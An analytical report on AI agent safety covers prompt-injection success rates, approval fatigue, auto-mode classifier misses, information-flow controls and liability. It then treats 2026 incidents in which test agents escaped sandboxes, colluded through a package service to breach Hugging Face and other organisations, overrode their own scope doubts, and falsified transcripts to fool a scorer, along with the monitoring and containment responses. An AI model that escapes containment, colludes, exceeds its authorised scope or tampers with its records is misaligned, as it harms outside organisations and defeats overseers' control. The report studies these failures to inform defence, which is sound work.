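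If the 720 failed attacks were independent, the 3/n rule would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But they were repeats of 72 scenarios, and if the repeats added no information, the bound rises to about 4%. Even at a rate of 0.4%, an attacker who sent the same email to 100,000 people with agents could succeed up to 400 times.

Attack success rates from different tests are not comparable because the tests count different things. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Anthropic reported 1.4% for the same model in its browser extension with new safeguards switched on, also against an attacker with 100 attempts, but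 that figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded.

The Gray Swan figures also show that success depends heavily on the target. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some targets resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. An average rate is therefore of little use to a traveller judging the safety of a particular booking.

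Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But it warns that, in at least some settings, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Recent results are far better than those from 2025, but nobody has shown that they would hold against an attacker who studies one agent for months.

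### Whether users notice a dangerous request

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would also accept them.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. The company replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and the testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 89% of them.

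Using both checks would have caught 943 commands, barely more than the 937 that auto mode caught alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, the testers should have caught about 16 of them. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently hard for people to catch too, which weakens the case for counting human approval as a separate second layer.

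Anthropic, which designed and published the study, benefits if users stop approving actions by hand. The testers also worked in a practice environment, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. These limitations don't easily explain the decline over a session, which looks like the same automation bias that affected the Patriot crews.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and intervening (on the loop).

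That interpretation is only partly convincing. The agent does more by itself in those sessions, so there is more to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow or excessive. None of the five leading reasons was specifically to stop something dangerous. A typical turn lasts about 45 seconds, which a person can easily watch, but the longest run for over 45 minutes. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, and Claude did the classifying.

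### What automatic approval misses

Before release, Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action but wrongly classed it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite shared history. Similarly, "book my flight" does not settle whether the agent may accept a stopover, buy insurance or cancel an existing ticket to make room for the new one.

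Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the classifier, and the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions across 128 scenarios about running software systems. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81% figure is not an estimate of everyday performance, though real requests are often ambiguous too.

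Many of those misses were file edits that never reached the classifier. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a separate comparison of approval systems, describes the same exemption, which covers file operations that Claude Code already allows in the working folder. The exemption is reasonable when an edit is easy to undo, but it leaves a safety gap when the edited file controls something outside the folder, such as a live website.

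Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends personal review of important changes to live systems. Few users check every action that carefully, so auto mode is probably an improvement for most.

### Fixed rules on where data may go

Classifiers estimate whether an action looks dangerous. Another approach instead tracks where each piece of data came from. The software labels data as it arrives, carries the labels along as the agent works, and applies fixed rules to every action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built an agent of this kind called PRUDENTIA (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

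One label records whether data is trusted. The user's request is trusted and an email from outside is not. Anything the agent derives from both is untrusted:

trusted + untrusted → untrusted

A second label lists who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Two rules use these labels. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if untrusted data has influenced neither the decision to act nor the details that matter. An action that sends data out may also go ahead if every recipient is allowed to read that data. Otherwise the software blocks the action or asks the user.

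The agent still has to read the email. PRUDENTIA, like an earlier system called FIDES, stores untrusted text in a sealed variable. The main model, which plans the task, can refer to the variable but can't read its contents, so a hidden instruction in the email never reaches that model. The main model can pass the variable to a second model, which works in isolation and might extract the conference date. The main model can then use the date, still sealed and untrusted, to search for flights.

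Sometimes the main model has to read the text. It can open the variable, after which its later actions will need approval, or it can first ask the user to vouch for the email. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user answers one question to vouch for it, instead of ten to approve each item. PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by giving the planning model the rules and having it try to choose the option that requires fewer questions.

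Kolluri and colleagues measure this with the share of tasks an agent completes using at most k approvals, where k = 0 means that it never has to ask. They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. The results below are for OpenAI's o3-mini, an older model:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% |
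| The same agent with labels and rules | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

WASP tests browser agents on simulated versions of the code-sharing site GitLab and the forum Reddit. Across four models, planted instructions diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases. None diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. However, the tasks were very easy for this design because the agent only had to post a comment or vote for a post, and never needed to read what the attacker had written. Booking a flight from an email is harder because the date is in the untrusted text.

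The guarantee against injection also depends on correct labels, trustworthy tools and a user who makes good decisions. In their AgentDojo tests, Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject any harmful action they were asked to approve. The experiment with 1,053 testers suggests that this assumption overestimates people. Fewer approval requests should still help, because people were more alert at the start of a session than after 50 requests.

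Labels don't indicate whether an action is wise. If the second model misreads 15 May as 14 May, or the user vouches for an email from a fake conference organiser, the booking can still satisfy every rule. Kolluri and colleagues accept that their method does not protect against such errors. A sensible product would use fixed rules to guard against theft and hijacking, and keep a well-designed checkout screen to catch ordinary mistakes.

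### How much outsiders can check

Most developers publish too little for anyone to properly compare their safeguards. At the end of 2025, the developers of 25 of the 30 products in the index had disclosed no internal safety results. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three products (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Four products had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Customers can't rely on unpublished tests, but some companies may have done good tests that the index misses because it counts only public documents.

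Published incidents are also patchy. Eight of the 30 products had known incidents or reported security concerns, including several security flaws in Comet that let a malicious page give the agent commands. Researchers discovered most of these. Anthropic's internal log includes a case that did harm a user's work. An employee asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted branches in the shared repository that matched a pattern, though the employee may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

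No attacker was involved, and each step was a plausible way to follow the instruction. Anthropic does not report whether anyone recovered the work. It now uses the case as an example of what auto mode should block. A request to "clean up my inbox" is just as ambiguous, and many people keep tickets, contracts and photographs in their inboxes.

### The case for learning after release

Developers can answer that they learn from use faster than any weapons programme or machine builder. Anthropic ran auto mode internally, then offered it as an option, and later made it the default for individuals and small teams while giving large companies more time to review the change. When Apollo found weaknesses, engineers strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks the engineers had not seen. In a separate test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials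 outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Large-scale monitoring adds evidence that slower industries lack. Anthropic's autonomy study sampled almost a million agent actions, far more data than the Ohio study of robot injuries had. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and the company could not always tell real actions from simulated ones.

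This is a serious argument, and a fault in an app is easier to fix than one in a missile battery. But the evidence arrives after the public has started using the product, and each update makes some of it out of date. Monitoring also mainly detects the problems its designers anticipated. When Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode, it examined only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and a flight booked for the wrong day would probably never be flagged.

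Rising test scores can also mislead. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Developers' own controls can also fail, as several did in 2026 when agents left their test environments. Fast correction is a good reason to allow low-stakes uses early, but developers should show their evidence before agents are allowed to make payments or delete personal files.

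### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can presume some of this when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update.

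The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. If an agent destroys a family's photographs, the owner may have a claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a consumer could not use it to recover the cost of a ticket that an agent bought by mistake. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business, so someone who runs an agent made by volunteers may have no manufacturer to sue. A company that builds the same code into a paid product would be liable for it.

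For the wrong ticket, the traveller would have to rely on other rules. EU law on digital services requires a service to match its contract and description, and entitles consumers to a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract if it does not. National law determines any compensation. The usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase does not cover flights, so the cost of an honest mistake depends heavily on the airline's terms.

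Under payment law, a customer's right to a refund depends on consent. European banks must normally refund a payment that the customer did not authorise, but a user who approved the checkout screen has probably authorised the payment, even if the date was wrong. In the United States, federal rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. This protection generally does not cover transfers by someone the consumer gave the card or password to, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is unsettled whether an AI agent counts as such a person. American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product.

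Under these rules, a developer can point to the traveller's click at checkout as proof of consent, even though its own research may show that people often click without reading. Courts should therefore ask what the screen showed and how many approval requests came before it. A log of both would help the traveller as well as the developer, if the traveller can get a copy.

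## Developers' agents that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entered real organisations' computer systems without authorisation during tests of how much harm new models could do. Consumer products place a classifier, a sandbox or an approval request between an agent and the outside world. Developers switch some of these protections off for such tests, because they learn little about a model's abilities if it refuses to attack anything. The test environment then has to contain the agent by itself.

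| Case | When | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic searched old test records after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic examined sessions that its first search had left out | 9 September |
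| Google's Gemini, three organisations | May | Unclear from public statements | Press reports in September |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. Each agent had to work alone in a sandbox with no direct access to the internet. It could obtain software packages only through a service inside OpenAI's research network. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how agents used that service first to leave one another messages and later to reach the internet.

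METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

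The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. During its investigation, commercial models' guardrails could not distinguish its staff from an attacker, so it analysed the logs with an open model on its own hardware. The agents also misused a customer's program at the cloud company Modal and an account at an unnamed storage company. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

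Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The package service crashed on 4 July, and responders discovered that it had been taken over. They rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

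Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI quickly published its role, one day after making the connection. However, it was slow to detect the attack, since the first alert that led to the discovery came eight days after the attack began and concerned OpenAI's own network.

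### Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's production systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). The tests were simulated hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet.

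Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a developer that inspected a few hundred runs would probably have found none of the six. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions either, according to the news site The State of AI.

Anthropic's first review was also incomplete. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three companies' cases and describes a fourth Anthropic incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 reached outside systems in January. The review had left out the relevant sessions, so Anthropic did not disclose the incident until about eight months after it happened. A review that finds no incidents is weak evidence unless the reviewers can show that they had all the records.

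Irregular also ran the tests in which Gemini entered protected systems at three organisations. Google said that Gemini had treated the sites as part of the test, that it stopped in all three cases, and that the organisations had been notified. According to Raftari, Google did not publicise the incidents at first because it judged that the organisations had suffered no damage. Damage is a poor criterion for disclosure, because other developers can also learn from incidents that do none. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI had published its own.

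### Misconfigured boundaries and defeated ones

In the first three Anthropic incidents and the Gemini cases, people believed an environment was offline when it was not. A simple program inside the sandbox can catch this mistake by trying to reach an outside address before each run and at intervals during it. If anything answers, the test stops.

The same check would have been falsely reassuring at OpenAI. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through by another route. The chance of an escape is not constant when an agent is searching for a way out, and at OpenAI one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others. The 3/n rule therefore does not apply, and a thousand runs without incident would not have justified much confidence.

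Testing this kind of boundary requires an attacker, human or software, who tries hard to break it. The result covers only agents no more capable than that attacker, so a new model can make the evidence out of date even if the sandbox has not changed.

OpenAI wrongly assumed that its agents were isolated from each other, much as Anthropic wrongly assumed that its environment was offline, but OpenAI's agents also defeated a real barrier to the internet. They could exchange messages without exploiting a security flaw, because they used access that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. METR understands that the package service was never designed to stop its users from communicating. In early July OpenAI closed the routes it knew about but kept a shared service that agents could write to, and the agents soon had a new message board.

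In the simulated chemical plant described earlier, the interlocks were outside the agent's reach. OpenAI's agents could attack part of their own boundary.

### How far the agents recognised the limits

The instructions for each ExploitGym task permitted agents to exploit only one specified flaw. METR found that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board took part.

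OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes some of the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that the attack was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". Another paused over a similar doubt, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as permission. A few left the group, including one that wrote of the activity, "clearly unethical. We won’t."

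Impossible tasks were a major cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also found that its engineers had unknowingly rewarded similar shortcuts during training, and that agents probed beyond the permitted environment more often as one training run progressed.

The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises the search for solutions, while METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They agree that the attack was pointless even as a way to cheat. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found it.

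The behaviour of Anthropic's models was easier to excuse, because their instructions described an offline simulation. In one case, a fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. But Raftari reports that Anthropic also identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. One internal model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Gemini stopped only after it had gained access, which limited the intrusion but did not prevent it.

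The agents' behaviour also affects how far investigators can trust the records. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. The falsified entries METR found were small experiments, and the agents said they aimed to fool the scorer rather than people. Even so, investigators can treat a log as good evidence only if the agent cannot change it.

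METR's findings warrant some caution. There was too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that the model gave a misleading picture. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

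### Pauses and new controls

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its internal tests too.

OpenAI's technical report and its summary mix completed changes with plans:

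| OpenAI's measure | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Remove the shared package service from the research environment where the tests ran | Done |
| Monitor the models' written reasoning during training and tests that use tools | Required for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Pause the activity unless responders can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | In force |
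| Stop every run of a given test across the company | In development |
| Shut tests down automatically if nobody answers an alert | In development |

The 30-minute rule may be the most important change. In June the responders had an alert and let the run continue. Under the new rule, a run is paused when there is uncertainty, so whoever wants to continue has to produce the evidence, as in a safety case. At Hugging Face, the agents took just under 13 hours to get from one compromised process to control across several groups of machines, so half an hour would have been fast enough, but it may be too slow for later models.

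OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but engineers had improved the monitor using lessons from the incident, so it is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would detect unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI also found that its production instructions and software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. This result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, and full protections cannot be used in tests meant to measure what an unprotected model can do.

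Raftari lists Anthropic's remedies, which include checking environments before a test begins, confirming that tasks are solvable, and using classifiers to block suspicious actions and alert people. The environment checks directly address the misconfiguration.

Outside scrutiny has covered only part of the problem. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the planned remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR spent six days at OpenAI but examined neither question. Anthropic has also engaged METR to investigate the fourth incident.

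### The Boundary Assurance Stack

Raftari proposes a more general remedy, the Boundary Assurance Stack. It has five layers of control, and named people are accountable for all of them. Most of it is familiar from older safety and security engineering.

| Layer | Main requirement | Established counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and safe exit | A machine-readable list of permitted targets and actions, and a way for the agent to give up | Defined operating conditions and a safe fallback |
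| Least capability | Only the tools, credentials and time that the task needs | The security principle of least privilege |
| Independent containment | Network limits that the agent cannot alter | Interlocks and separate safety controllers |
| Monitoring | Checks on actions and their effects, including contact between runs | Intrusion detection |
| Response and accountability | Stop conditions set in advance, and evidence before a restart | Emergency stops and incident investigation |

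Treating an impossible task as a hazard is newer, as is looking for cooperation between agents that should be separate. Before a run starts, its owners must also complete a "risk case", which is what Haddon-Cave wanted to call safety cases after the Nimrod disaster.

The layers help only if they do not fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that checkers from different organisations can still share blind spots if they use the same or similar models. It suggests measuring this by comparing how often a checker misses an agent's own errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. If a monitor misses 10% of the agent's own errors and 2% of the planted ones, the ratio is 5, whereas it would be 1 if the monitor's failures were independent of the agent's. The method would suit OpenAI's monitoring, particularly if the monitor and the agent come from the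 same model family.

Raftari's paper scores six aspects of a boundary from 0 to 1 and suggests taking either the lowest score or the product of all six. If each aspect scores 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of holding, the lowest score gives 90% and the product gives 53%. If the aspects failed independently and any one of them could stop the agent, the chance of stopping it would be 99.9999%. The right figure depends on how the aspects are connected and how often they fail together, and nobody has measured either.

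The evidence for the Stack as a whole is equally thin. Raftari derived it from the 2026 incidents, so they cannot also be used to test it. The paper sets out seven hypotheses and a programme of experiments but reports no results. One hypothesis is that giving agents a safe exit after repeated failure would reduce probing on unsolved tasks without hurting performance on solvable ones. ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks make that plausible, but an exit that agents used too readily would hide the abilities the test is meant to measure. The experiments would be run separately in sealed environments with hidden weaknesses and in supposedly offline ones with a live connection. Raftari accepts that it would count against the Stack if conventional controls did equally well at lower cost.
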